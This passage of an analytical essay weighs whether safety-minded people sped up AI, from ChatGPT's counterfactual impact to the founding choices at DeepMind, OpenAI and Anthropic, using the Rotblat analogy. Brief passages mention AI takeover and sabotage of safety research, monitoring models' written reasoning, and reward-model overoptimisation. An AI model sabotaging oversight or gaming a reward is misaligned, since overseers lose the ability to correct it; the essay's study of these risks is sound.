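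Christiano called the figure totally unreasonable. He thought Habryka gave one event so much credit that treating other events the same way would account for far more than all the variation in AI investment. Those other events included OpenAI's existence, the surprising success of transformers and Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively. He also thought the public would have noticed how good language models were by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, if not before. He suggested asking instead how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

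Habryka replied that he meant investment across the whole industry, which he estimated at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. He guessed that the total varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on which products succeeded. That part came to $50 billion to $125 billion, so ChatGPT had to account for 8 to 20 per cent of it for its effect to reach $10 billion. He found that plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

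Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. With other effects included, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. He also corrected his own complaint about adding up causes. If 100 independent causes each move investment up or down by $10 billion, their combined standard deviation is $100 billion rather than $1 trillion, which means many events can each have a large effect.

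Habryka still arrived at an estimate of 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, and would therefore speed it up three to five times as much as other AI spending. He also raised his estimate to account for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and for the further investment that the first $10 billion would attract.

Simple arithmetic can reproduce most of the gap. If progress is proportional to investment, 2 per cent more money for a year gives 2 per cent more progress, or about one week's worth. The assumptions below simplify the two men's positions.

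| Assumption about the extra $10 billion | Weeks brought forward |
|---|---|
| It adds 2 to 5 per cent to one year's investment | 1.0 to 2.6 |
| The same, but with returns half as large | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Each extra dollar counts three to five times | 3.1 to 13 |
| Each counts three to five times, and the money continues for a second year | 6.2 to 26 |
| Each counts three to five times, but GPT-4 would have attracted the same money 15 weeks later | 0.9 to 3.8 |

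The last row combines Habryka's multiplier with Christiano's belief about GPT-4, which OpenAI released 15 weeks after ChatGPT. The result is almost exactly Christiano's range, so the disagreement depends at least as much on how soon something else would have started the rush as on where the money went. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect by itself, ChatGPT could have brought AI forward by at most about 15 weeks, which is close to Habryka's upper figure. But OpenAI might have sold GPT-4 only to developers, as it first did with GPT-3, and the public might have kept underestimating language models for longer.

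The estimate in weeks depends little on the total invested. One commenter thought Habryka's total was much too high. If four big companies each invested $50 billion, with two dollars of capital for every dollar of salary, each would be paying about 55,000 people, a large part of its workforce. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies together, which makes $150 billion when added to Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups. If ChatGPT still explains 8 to 20 per cent of the variation due to products, its share of that smaller total is $3 billion to $7.5 billion, which is again 2 to 5 per cent.

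Later evidence favours Habryka on some points. When UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users, he raised his estimate of its impact by half. The investment boom also lasted, and by 2025 AI accounted for a large part of American economic growth, which fits his expectation that early investment would attract more. But the 2025 figures would look much the same if GPT-4 had started the boom in March 2023, so we can't tell from them by how many weeks ChatGPT sped up AI development. Google's spending plans for 2023 from before ChatGPT's release would be a better test.

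Habryka worried even more about the number of companies in the race. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the leading AGI laboratories, and thought their commitment to AI would make regulation harder. Another commenter thought big companies might welcome rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, and expected sudden breakthroughs to alarm the public into supporting regulation. Some of that alarm followed. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the heads of the three companies had signed the statement on extinction, and Britain had held a summit on AI safety. Because the boom came earlier, so did the political attention, which is partly why Christiano thinks waking people up a week sooner may even have been good.

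### Who else would have built it?

If OpenAI had not built ChatGPT, a similar system would most likely have come from another project run by people who feared AI. OpenAI's own team had the same background. Ngo remembers John Schulman presenting WebGPT, a system that searched the web, as an alignment project because models that could look things up would be more honest. This argument persuaded several alignment researchers to work on it, though a colleague on another project recalls arguing at the time that the honesty rationale was poor. A researcher close to the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

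DeepMind's equivalent, Sparrow, depended heavily on Irving. As Ngo remembers it, the only language work at DeepMind around 2018 and 2019 took place inside game-like environments. Hassabis has said of Sparrow, "I thought it wouldn't work because just using RL seemed too easy." Anthropic's assistant came from people who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI. Google's LaMDA is the main exception.

However, another lab could have taken OpenAI's place only if it was willing to launch a chatbot as well as able to build one. In November 2022 Anthropic was keeping Claude for research, and neither DeepMind nor Google had released its chatbot to the public. The nearest replacement for ChatGPT may therefore have been OpenAI's own next model. This supports Christiano's low estimate for the launch, but OpenAI cannot defend releasing one model by pointing out that it was about to release another.

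Each laboratory can truthfully claim that someone else would have launched a similar product anyway, even when the laboratories together cause nearly all of the acceleration. Suppose that three safety-minded laboratories, A, B and C, could launch a successful chatbot in November, January and March, and that the first company without safety motives would be ready the following November. The first launch would come two months later if only A held back, but a year later if all three did.

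- If A alone holds back, the chatbot arrives two months later, in January.
- If B or C alone holds back, nothing changes, because A launches first.
- If all three hold back, the chatbot arrives twelve months later.

Laboratory A can truthfully say that it brought the chatbot forward by only two months, and B and C can each say that they made no difference. These claims add up to two months, but together the three laboratories brought it forward by twelve. None of them counts the other ten months, because each assumes that the other two will go ahead.

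Adding up individual effects can also give too large a total. One of Christiano's commenters imagined two people who found a company together, neither of whom would have done it without the other. Each person's individual effect is the company's whole effect, so the two add up to twice what the company did. Economists sometimes avoid both errors with the Shapley value, which is the average of what a participant adds across every order in which the participants could have joined. In the chatbot example, this gives A about 5.7 months, B 3.7 and C 2.7, which add up to twelve apart from rounding. The Shapley value divides responsibility and doesn't predict what would happen if one laboratory dropped out.

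Staff at the three laboratories also knew one another and shared former colleagues and many of the same fears, so they could have discussed waiting far more easily than strangers could. Ngo calls the outcome a "colossal coordination failure". An agreement among the laboratories would have gained time only until an outsider caught up, and judging by LaMDA, Google might not have needed long.

The replacement premise looks stronger for small ideas. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, more than a year before it became mainstream. Ngo understands that she did not publicise it widely because she feared speeding up capabilities. A member of EleutherAI also urged the group to keep quiet about the technique, but now doubts that this made any difference. Others found it anyway, as one person can discover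 a simple prompt in an afternoon, whereas GPT-3 took a large team and a company willing to spend millions of dollars.

### Was OpenAI's path inevitable?

In a passage of *Empire of AI* that Ngo quotes, Karen Hao rejects the premise that someone else would have done what OpenAI did. She writes that everything OpenAI did was "the opposite of inevitable", and attributes its path to its billionaire backers, its unusual ideology, and Altman's drive, connections and talent for raising money. In her view, the enormous cost of its models and the race to scale them up could only have come from OpenAI.

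Ngo thinks she doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough. As computing gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to train a large language model, and eventually one of them will. But this can take a long time. Suppose a model cost $5 million to train in 2020, only OpenAI would pay that much, and others would pay at most $500,000. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the others have to wait more than six and a half years. If better algorithms also halve the cost every two years, they have to wait a little over three.

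Google could have afforded the model in 2020, so its willingness to spend mattered more than the price of chips. Hao's claim that this race could only have come from OpenAI is too strong, because Google had invented the transformer and built LaMDA. But Ngo's reply mainly addresses whether someone would have built large language models, and OpenAI could still have decided when. The reply also doesn't explain why companies would have scaled them up so fast or in such open competition.

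Christiano recognised the same disagreement between himself and Habryka. He tends to think that technological progress comes from fundamentals such as better hardware, while Habryka gives more weight to chance and particular decisions. A commenter on *What just happened?* who mostly sides with fundamentals still allows that the AI safety community brought AI forward, but by 24 to 48 months at most, arguing that unrelated groups had been scaling up neural networks since 2012.

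Estimates of four weeks and four years can both be reasonable because they measure the effects of different things. Christiano's four-week estimate is for a world without one product, but with OpenAI, GPT-3 and a nearly finished GPT-4. The four-year estimate is for a world without the whole community, including the people who started or staffed all three companies. Confusing the two leads defenders to understate how much the movement accelerated AI, or critics to overstate one researcher's share.

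### What was gained

Sam Marks argues that several things have gone well in AI safety, and that people overlook them when they describe its state as about as bad as it could be. Current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, with some help from safeguards. They often write out their reasoning in ordinary language, so people can roughly monitor their thinking. They are also useful for work that can't be scored automatically. Marks can imagine AI that was instead very good at increasing a bank balance but useless for investigating another model's behaviour or helping with alignment training.

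Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but thinks this was mostly luck. Marks accepts that one has to separate luck from the results of safety work. He partly attributes the benefits to language models. If safety-minded people chose language models and sped up their development, they deserve some credit for the benefits and some blame for the speed, but less of both if Google would have taken the same path soon afterwards. Another commenter says people conclude that speeding everything up is safer only by "a kind of accounting fraud", in which they take credit for their good effects and assume the bad ones would have happened anyway.

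Companies also have their own reasons to fix faults that customers can see. One commenter argues that if a company cannot align a model, it cannot deploy it, and without sales it cannot pay for the next one. On this view, without alignment research companies would have deployed AI more slowly, rather than releasing equally capable but unaligned models. This weakens the case for the first benefit on Marks's list, but only partly, because a company may be able to sell a model that behaves well in ordinary use and very badly in rare cases.

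The usefulness of models for safety work matters most to Marks's own plan, which is to develop AI in successive generations. Each generation must not take over or sabotage safety research, and must be good enough at that research to help make the next one safe. Small improvements in each generation's chance of going well therefore compound. If each of ten generations has a 95 per cent chance, there is about a 60 per cent chance that all ten go well. At 97 per cent each, it is about 74 per cent. These numbers are invented, and Ngo doubts that anyone could measure the real ones. He objects that developers have no reliable signal of how close a model is to taking over, so they could believe the plan was working until it failed.

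Defenders also credit the companies with having leaders who speak publicly about the danger. One commenter argues that if everyone worried about extinction had avoided AI fifteen years ago, Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on, no chief executive would have warned of catastrophe, and advocates of a pause would have approached senators as complete outsiders. Such warnings are a real benefit because they are harder to dismiss when they come from someone who would lose money by slowing down.

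But safety-minded founders did not always make a company outspoken about existential risk. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who joined in 2018, recalls that the company coached researchers to describe such risk as science-fiction alarmism. Staff had to advocate internally for months to relax this policy, although the resistance came from middle managers rather than senior leaders. The atmosphere improved as more safety researchers joined and the subject became respectable outside the company.

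People can also gain influence without making AI more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on governance at OpenAI, left and became a prominent critic. One commenter doubts that anyone would have noticed him if he had never joined. His influence is some evidence that working at an AI laboratory helps people gain influence, but not that training larger models there does.

### Doing nothing and doing something better

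Whether safety-minded people made things worse depends on the comparison. Two commenters on *What just happened?* agreed that the AI safety community as a whole had probably not harmed alignment compared with a world without it. They compared how well people could align models at each level of capability, regardless of when that level was reached. By that measure, the community may have done good even though dangerous AI will arrive sooner.

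One of the two thought the community could still have done better with obvious alternatives. The commenter estimated that 90 per cent of Anthropic's staff had worked on capabilities. If safety-minded people had refused to do that work, most of the staff might have spent those years on alignment. There could also have been many more independent groups testing models, and larger safety teams at other companies. The other replied that falling short of the best alternative is not the same as making things worse. Some people who cared about farm animals chose to work on the long-term future instead, and animals would be better off if they hadn't, but nobody would normally say these people had harmed animals.

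That comparison fits Anthropic less well than the community as a whole, because Anthropic itself trains frontier models, while the people who turned to the long-term future did not also build factory farms. Even the commenter who defended the community was unsure about Anthropic, and thought it fair to count it as a harm if Anthropic had drawn safety researchers into capabilities work.

The better alternative, holding back capabilities work, would have had drawbacks too. In early 2023, a research group in Prague that studies how complex systems of AI agents behave discussed several ways to get more out of existing language models and decided not to publish them. According to one member, the group then had trouble keeping people and raising money until 2026, and got almost no credit for what it had held back. Anthropic could pay hundreds of researchers because it sold a frontier model. If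 those people had refused to build one, philanthropists or governments would have had to fund their alignment research, and in 2021 it was far from certain that either would fund so many people.

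## Bad forecasting or bad moral reasoning

Safety-minded people brought AI forward by weeks or by years, but we can't tell from the size of the effect whether their thinking was flawed, or how. There are five possible explanations. They may have made a reasonable forecast that proved wrong, or a careless one. They may have rationalised something they wanted to do anyway. They may have forecast well but followed a faulty moral rule, such as one that lets expected benefits override a promise or the need for consent from the people who would bear the risk. Or they may never have believed the safety argument they gave.

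### One decision with five explanations

A hypothetical engineer, Marta, fears that drilling for gas on the hill above her town could cause a landslide. She joins a company that wants to drill there. She says that another company will do it if hers doesn't, and that she will be more careful. Her skill lets the company start two years early, and no other company ever tries to drill there.

| Explanation | What happened | What would have prevented it |
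|---|---|---|
| Reasonable forecast that proved wrong | Two rivals had applied for licences, and both went bankrupt in a crash that nobody expected. | Nothing she could fairly have done |
| Careless forecast | She heard about a rival in a café and never looked at the public register of licences, which listed none. | An hour with the register |
| Rationalisation | She found one lapsed application in the register and sincerely took it as proof of a rival. She would have dismissed it if the job had been unpaid. | Asking someone with nothing to gain |
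| Faulty moral rule | Two rivals had applied, as in the first case. But she had promised the residents a vote before any drilling, and she broke the promise because she expected to save lives. | Keeping the promise |
| Insincerity | She never believed in a rival. The story got her the permit. | Officials checking her claims |

Marta takes the same job and gives the same speech in every row. The explanations can also combine, since someone who badly wants a job may avoid looking at the register because of what it might show.

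### How to tell them apart

Whether Marta's forecast was reasonable or careless depends on what she could have known at the time. If she never looked at the register, she was careless, even if a rival later appeared. Applying this test means ignoring what people learned afterwards, which is hard for anyone who knows the outcome.

Warnings from informed critics are useful evidence because they show that someone foresaw the harm. But every large project has critics, and some are right by luck, so a warning counts for more if the critic gave the right reason. The reply to a warning often reveals more than the warning itself about whether the mistake was in forecasting or in moral reasoning.

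Another sign is whether all the errors favoured the person who made them. Suppose a founder got five estimates wrong, and each error made building look better. Honest, independent errors are equally likely to fall on either side, so the chance that all five would favour building is about 3 per cent. If a rationaliser's errors favour building 80 per cent of the time, the chance is about 33 per cent, or roughly ten times as high. But if three of the five errors follow from a single belief, those three count as one, which leaves three independent errors and reduces the ratio to about four.

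Selection can produce the same pattern without any self-deception. As in the unilateralist's curse, the few people who start a laboratory will mostly be those whose honest errors made starting one look most worthwhile. Similarly, one commenter on *What just happened?* argues that competitive fields tend to promote people who seek power, so the behaviour of those at the top is a poor guide to whether most people in the field are deceiving themselves.

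How people respond to new evidence is a better guide to motive. An honest forecaster who went ahead because she expected a rival to do so loses that reason when she learns that no rival is coming, whereas a rationaliser soon finds another reason for keeping the same job. Promises are also informative once they become hard to keep. A company that keeps a promise when doing so hurts its business probably meant it. Breaking a promise is weaker evidence of insincerity, since circumstances change and sincere people can be weak-willed.

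These tests are poor at detecting a faulty moral rule. Detecting one requires assuming the forecast was right and asking whether the act was still wrong. Marta broke her word to the residents whether or not a rival was coming. Someone who thinks it is wrong to hurry others towards a grave danger without asking them could fault DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic even if their forecasts were right, because none of them asked the public. Most consequentialists would not consider this a fault if the danger fell overall.

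### Rationalisation and deference inside OpenAI

Ngo, who was working at OpenAI by 2021, writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined. He suspects that earlier recruits cared less about prestige, but that similar emotional drives distorted their reasoning too, and that working at OpenAI distorted it further. He thinks many people in the field badly want to do something that feels important, and favour whatever arguments allow them to do it.

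Deference made this worse. Ngo describes a habit of flinching away from criticising powerful people, or even thinking cynically about them. When Altman argued that faster progress would reduce a computing overhang, Ngo avoided considering that Altman might not mean it. He writes that Altman's voice and manner seem so sincere that people explain away the discrepancies. Ngo did not decide that Altman had been lying about his motives until he heard about Altman's plans for chip factories.

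While writing his essay, Ngo revisited a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few before ChatGPT to discuss the community's reluctance to criticise AGI companies. He found that he had strongly downvoted it, which he thinks was because he feared alienating OpenAI. This matters for the test about critics, because a lack of public warnings is weak evidence that nobody saw a problem if informed people kept quiet or downvoted those who spoke up.

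Jan Kulveit, a member of the Prague group that held back its ideas about language models, explains in the comments how this can happen without anyone lying. He says people's beliefs shift until the rewarding course of action seems acceptable, or even helpful, and that hardly anyone decides to help kill everyone for a lot of money. He doesn't think intelligence protects against this, because intelligent people come up with cleverer justifications.

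Ngo also thinks the chains of justification grew too long for anyone to check. Amodei scaled up language models partly so that researchers could train them on human feedback. Christiano worked on that training partly to prepare for more ambitious methods, which were supposed to address the hard part of alignment. Each man could defend his own step, but if each of the three steps had an even chance of working, scaling had only a one in eight chance of helping with the hard part.

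Ngo's confession is strong evidence about himself, since he gains little by looking sycophantic, but weaker evidence about his colleagues. One OpenAI researcher recalls opposing several of these arguments at the time and does not recognise the description. Another commenter thinks honest disagreement explains more than motivated reasoning does. For example, someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment work will see less harm in making them more capable. Critics have incentives too. A third commenter told Ngo that his contrarian posts had probably won him more respect than his job at OpenAI.

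### DeepMind's sale

DeepMind's sale to Google looks most like a case of careless forecasting. The founders could have foreseen that Google would want control of AGI, yet they sold without settling who could enforce the promised oversight.

The founders do better on the other tests. Stuart Armstrong, who understood the danger of racing as well as anyone, welcomed the ethics board, and few other outsiders knew enough about the terms to criticise them. The founders became rich, but they turned down a higher offer from Facebook, which had rejected the board, and they started trying to repair the agreement within about a year. They were therefore very probably sincere in 2014. It is much less clear whether Hassabis's later preference for personal influence over formal oversight was a lesson from experience or a rationalisation for staying. The main verdict could change if the full text of the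 2014 contract showed that the founders had a remedy outsiders don't know about.

### OpenAI's founding

OpenAI's founders were careless, and probably rationalised too. They seem not to have estimated how Google would respond, and Sutskever ignored Scott Alexander's worry about speed when he replied to Alexander's essay.

OpenAI's leaders changed their minds about how much computing power they needed and whether donations could pay for it. Each time, they concluded that OpenAI should grow, and never decided that the plan had become too dangerous or too expensive to be worth it. Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that the prospect of money had driven some of their decisions.

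There is some evidence that the promise of openness was insincere. Only weeks after Altman made it, Sutskever and Musk agreed in private that openness was temporary and useful for recruitment. The case for carelessness is strong, but the case for rationalisation is weaker because the emails are incomplete and the four men had different motives. Nothing in the emails suggests that the founders' fear of Google was fake.

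### RLHF and Yudkowsky's praise

In the comments on Ngo's essay, one participant wrote that Yudkowsky, despite his criticism of OpenAI, had very much liked the RLHF paper. Another corrected this, saying that he had praised the 2020 paper on summarisation by Christiano's team.

OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* measured how hard a language model could be trained against a reward model before its summaries got worse. Past that point, the score kept rising while the summaries deteriorated. Yudkowsky said he was happy the team had realised that "this breaks down if you load it too much" and had then measured how much. He called this unprecedented at the time and still rare, because researchers seldom imagine what might break before they see it break.

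Ngo called this surprising and said it should noticeably change his view. It moved him, "maybe" and "a bit", from thinking the work had predictably gone badly towards thinking it was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. He added that his idea of good science differs from Yudkowsky's. The shift seems about the right size, because Yudkowsky had praised a careful measurement of how the method fails, and he could do that while disliking the method's commercial effects. Still, if a critic as harsh as Yudkowsky could find something to admire in the paper in 2020, the harm cannot have been obvious from it.

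Christiano also left OpenAI for a small organisation doing theoretical alignment research, which is hard to explain by a love of prestige. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, made the same move. Ngo replies that a few years at an AGI company bring most of the available prestige, so leaving afterwards means giving up less. His better objection is that Christiano's later defence of RLHF did not discuss OpenAI's finding that labellers preferred a small InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. Ngo thinks Christiano should have said so if he doubted that result.

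The work up to 2020 is probably best explained by a reasonable forecast that proved partly wrong. Christiano expected more ambitious methods to become practical much sooner than they did, an error that favoured his own project. Researchers who applied RLHF to OpenAI's products in 2021 and 2022 are harder to defend. By then the method's commercial value was no longer hypothetical, and Habryka was warning people about it.

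### Anthropic's founding

Unlike OpenAI's founders, Anthropic's founders had already watched a laboratory with a safety mission give way to commercial pressure, so they had good reason to ask how their own company would resist it. Other informed people saw the danger in 2021. Tallinn worried about proliferation even as he invested, and Wei Dai declined to invest.

Anthropic's leaders have a mixed record on commitments that put the company at a disadvantage. They held back Claude's release in 2022 and refused the Pentagon's terms, but they dropped the commitment to pause and let supporters believe the company would stay behind the frontier. Ngo notes that no employee has publicly resigned over the change.

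The reasons for Anthropic's work have also multiplied. Ngo hears its staff talk about promoting alignment, beating OpenAI, beating China and, increasingly, beating Republicans. Another commenter sees a shift across the field, from advancing alignment faster than capabilities to putting careful people in power, and calls it an "amber flag". People can honestly have several reasons for one act, so the change is only a mild warning sign. It would be more worrying if the new reasons had appeared just as the old ones failed.

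The founding is probably best explained by a defensible forecast about safety research, which did need strong models in some areas, and a careless one about how well the company would withstand competition. Confidence in this explanation should be low. Rationalisation is more likely to explain the later decisions than the founding, and private records of why the leaders gave up the pause could settle much of the question. Whatever their forecasts, the leaders may also have been morally at fault, since some people gave money or years of work on an understanding that the leaders did not correct.

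### Would better forecasts have been enough?

Some people would say that none of this counts against consequentialism, because someone who misjudges the results has merely applied it badly and needs to forecast better. Defenders can also point out that weighing consequences doesn't always produce the convenient answer, as when Wei Dai refused to invest in Anthropic.

Ngo thinks the method is part of the problem. If people predictably arrive at the answer they stand to gain from, telling them to forecast better will not help much, because the error comes from what they want.

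A consequentialist can try to correct for this. In the invented case earlier, a group expected a benefit of 0.010 from building and a harm of 0.006. Suppose it knows that groups like itself usually overstate the benefit by a factor of two. Halving the benefit gives 0.005, so the group should not build, and it can reach that answer without giving up its moral theory. But the group has to choose the correction, and the same bias can affect that choice. If it decides that it is more honest than most and divides by only 1.5, the benefit is about 0.0067 and it builds.

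Consequentialism therefore still works as a standard for judging what people did, but it works badly as a decision procedure for people who stand to gain and who check their own reasoning. One commenter accepts that rationalisation is probably common but sees no good alternative to reasoning about counterfactuals. That is a fair objection to banning such reasoning, but not to having someone else check it. Better forecasts would also not have prevented the misleading promises. OpenAI's recruits needed the founders to tell them how long openness would last, not a more accurate estimate of when AGI would arrive.

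### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat also helped to build something he feared because someone worse might build it first. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he describes months of mental torment in 1939 after he realised a uranium bomb might be possible, and how he eventually justified working on one as a deterrent to Hitler. His professor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, would not advise him but said he would not do such work himself. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat, by then in Liverpool, decided to go ahead. He reached Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in January 1944.

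Rotblat's forecast was already wrong. Germany had practically abandoned its bomb project as early as 1942, according to *The Early Days of Pugwash*. But Rotblat had no way of checking this, and his fear was reasonable. During 1944 he saw how much money and labour the Americans needed, and doubted that Germany could match it in the middle of a war. But he kept working because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut, according to a passage in *Joseph Rotblat*. In October, by his account, the head of the British team told him that intelligence showed no German bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

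In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, Rotblat explains why others who had joined for the same reason stayed. Most often they were curious to see whether their calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Security officers had meanwhile compiled a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to give secrets to the Soviets. They conceded that it was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he could not persuade his colleagues by example.

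Much of this depends on Rotblat's memory. The historian who interviewed him was surprised that anyone at Los Alamos had such intelligence by October. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) points to papers that are inconsistent with parts of his account. His biographer, Brown, writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025) that the departure was far more complicated than Rotblat made it sound, but no less noble. The broad story is still a good example of someone changing course when his reason for the work no longer applied, even though it took some personal sacrifice.

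Rotblat's reason could lapse because it depended on whether one rival, Germany, was building a bomb. The argument that someone else will build it applies as long as any competitor exists, and each laboratory that acts on it gives the next one more reason to do the same. OpenAI's founders did have a specific rival in mind, Google, which is no longer alone in the field. They could argue that their reason still holds because Google might pull ahead again if OpenAI stopped, whereas a defeated Germany could not restart its project. That difference is real, but it also means there is no clear point at which OpenAI's original reason would stop applying.

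Forty years after leaving Los Alamos, Rotblat wrote that he was not sure he had learned enough and could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

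## What the record says about ends-justify-means reasoning

Yudkowsky warned against this kind of reasoning two years before DeepMind existed. His essay *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) starts from the idea that revolutionaries sincerely believe they are morally better than the rulers they overthrow, and that power then corrupts them too. He suggests this pattern evolved because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. If so, a person's feeling that others would benefit if they took charge is poor evidence that others actually would.

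Yudkowsky therefore proposes that people should never cheat to gain power, even if doing so would benefit their whole group. He deliberately includes cases where the benefit is real, because he expects people to claim that theirs is one of them. His reasoning is still consequentialist, since he expects the rule to give better results than case-by-case judgement. He would recommend the opposite rule for creatures that exaggerated the harm of helping themselves, because they would otherwise give up even things they needed to live.

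This rule forbids less than critics of the AI companies might like. It would not have stopped anyone from founding DeepMind or OpenAI, because starting a company isn't cheating. It bears more directly on OpenAI's promise of openness, and on Anthropic's leaders letting supporters believe that the company would stay behind the frontier.

Karnofsky published *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* in September 2022, after he had left OpenAI's board. The essay is about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has strongly influenced AI safety. Karnofsky warns that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside, which is dangerous unless it is exactly the right thing. He argues that effective altruists cannot define or measure "good", and that some want as many people as possible to live in the far future while others want close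 to the opposite.

Karnofsky also worried that a community would be unusually deceptive if 80 per cent of its members thought that doing the most good requires keeping promises and 20 per cent thought it sometimes requires breaking them. The honest majority might then have less reason to stay honest. He thought that honesty probably serves most versions of the good, but doubted that anyone could prove this convincingly enough to keep nearly everyone honest.

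Karnofsky believed that most effective altruists avoided these dangers because they were moderate and didn't take the theory too far. A commenter replied that the desire to fit in already pushed people towards moderation, and that they also needed reminding why maximising matters. Karnofsky became less reassured after FTX collapsed two months later.

### From these cases to a general distrust

The argument from the history of AI to a general distrust of such reasoning has four premises:

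1. People who feared AI justified building, funding or improving it by the results they expected.
2. They brought about the opposite of what they said they wanted.
3. Their way of reasoning was a main cause of this.
4. The same cause will affect other people who reason this way.

If all four are true, we should distrust ends-justify-means arguments, especially from people who would gain power by acting on them.

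In *What just happened?*, Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He concludes that neither people with this tendency nor communities that fail to hold them accountable can be trusted with great power. He wants honest public conversations about what happened rather than a tribunal. He wants individuals to demand these conversations, and to decide whom to work for and whom to fund partly by who is willing to have them.

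Ngo intends this argument to hold whether or not faster AI turns out to be bad. If a group sets out to advance alignment more than capabilities and does the reverse, it has failed by its own standard, even if the resulting AI cures cancer. He therefore doesn't have to weigh AI's benefits against its harms, but he still has to say what would have happened to alignment and capabilities without the group, which is also a judgement about consequences. In the discussion of the first part of *What just happened?*, one reader asked how the two would have compared if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research, and Ngo has no estimate of this.

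The premise about causes is harder to defend. Another reader's simpler explanation is that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race to build it. On this view there may have been no mistake, because no feasible plan would have achieved a much better balance between capabilities and alignment. This could explain why warnings about AGI helped to inspire DeepMind and OpenAI, but not why DeepMind's founders sold the company before settling who could enforce the promised oversight, or why OpenAI's founders left no estimate of how Google would respond to them.

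Ngo's own account suggests that power may have mattered more than ends-justify-means reasoning. He does not think alignment researchers are unusually unethical, and he knows of no community of similar size that could resist the corrupting effects of so much power. If power did matter more, we have as much reason to worry about powerful people who claim to follow strict rules.

### A small and unrepresentative sample

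The same people appear in several of the five cases (DeepMind, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy's grant, RLHF and Anthropic). Amodei worked on RLHF, advised Open Philanthropy, led research at OpenAI and then founded Anthropic. Musk invested in DeepMind before he helped start OpenAI, and Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. The later projects were also partly reactions to the earlier ones. Five bad results would therefore be much weaker evidence than five from strangers working on unrelated problems.

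These cases are also well known because they affected AI so much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people act on ends-justify-means arguments about AI. Eighty change very little, ten do a lot of good outside the leading companies, and ten speed up AI a great deal. A history of the leading companies will include most of the ten who sped up AI and leave out nearly everyone else. Its readers may conclude that such arguments usually backfire, although in this example only one in ten did.

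A better test would start from the decisions rather than the results. Someone could list every grant Open Philanthropy made to reduce AI risk in its first five years of funding such work, note the reasoning behind each, and count how many helped, failed or did harm. This would cover only one organisation, but it would include little-known grants as well as famous ones.

Yudkowsky thinks history justifies the usual prohibitions, although his essay gives no figures, so his distrust of ends-justify-means reasoning does not depend on a handful of AI companies. If he is right, the AI cases only need to fit a pattern that people already had good reason to expect. But his pattern involves murder and illegitimate seizures of power, whereas most of the disputed decisions in AI were legal and ordinary for a technology company.

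### Judging a policy by its record

People can judge a policy for making decisions by its record, even when nobody can say whether a particular decision was right. Similarly, one death is weak evidence about a surgeon's judgement, but it is strong evidence if half of her patients die and only a tenth of her colleagues' do.

Sam Marks accepts this. When he read Ngo's account of Christiano's choices, he kept thinking that he would have done the same, and he does not plan to argue that this time will be different. He says he should change the policy they share if it has made things worse. But he disputes that it has, citing benefits such as models that mostly avoid doing damage.

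Marks also points out a bias against his own side. Retrospective assessments tend to favour action, particularly action that brings the power to do more, because the results of acting are easier to see than the results of holding back.

He asked Ngo for a more careful analysis of the benefits. Ngo replied that this would mean evaluating counterfactuals that he doesn't think anyone can evaluate reliably. That may be true, but it leaves Ngo's case incomplete. The surgeon's record is informative because other surgeons treat similar patients. Without some comparison, a bad result could just mean the problem was very hard.

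### What restraint achieved and cost

The people who held back are the closest thing to a comparison group. Ngo praises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, for keeping its research private by default because it feared speeding up capabilities. He offers no evidence of how much acceleration this prevented, and such evidence would be hard to find because outsiders can't judge the importance of results they haven't seen. Secrecy also keeps other researchers from checking or building on the work, and Marks thinks it stymies progress.

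MIRI is also an awkward example of restraint. Wei Dai points out that for years it planned to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team. Dai also says a former employee told him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. If MIRI hoped to build AGI first, it would have had reasons for secrecy other than restraint. Ngo replies that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully", because its first step was to develop a theory of how intelligent agents work, and MIRI did not spend large sums on systems it didn't understand. This is a real advantage over the plans of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it comes from MIRI's plan to start with theory, not from a rejection of ends-justify-means reasoning.

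Ngo's other main example is Janus, who kept chain-of-thought prompting fairly quiet. Leo Gao urged EleutherAI to do the same, but he now doubts that it changed anything and is not sure he would do it again. He told Ngo that the episode was not great evidence for Ngo's position. Ngo had also contrasted these outsiders with Amodei, whom he accused of being unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws, but he later withdrew that accusation, which removed much of the contrast.

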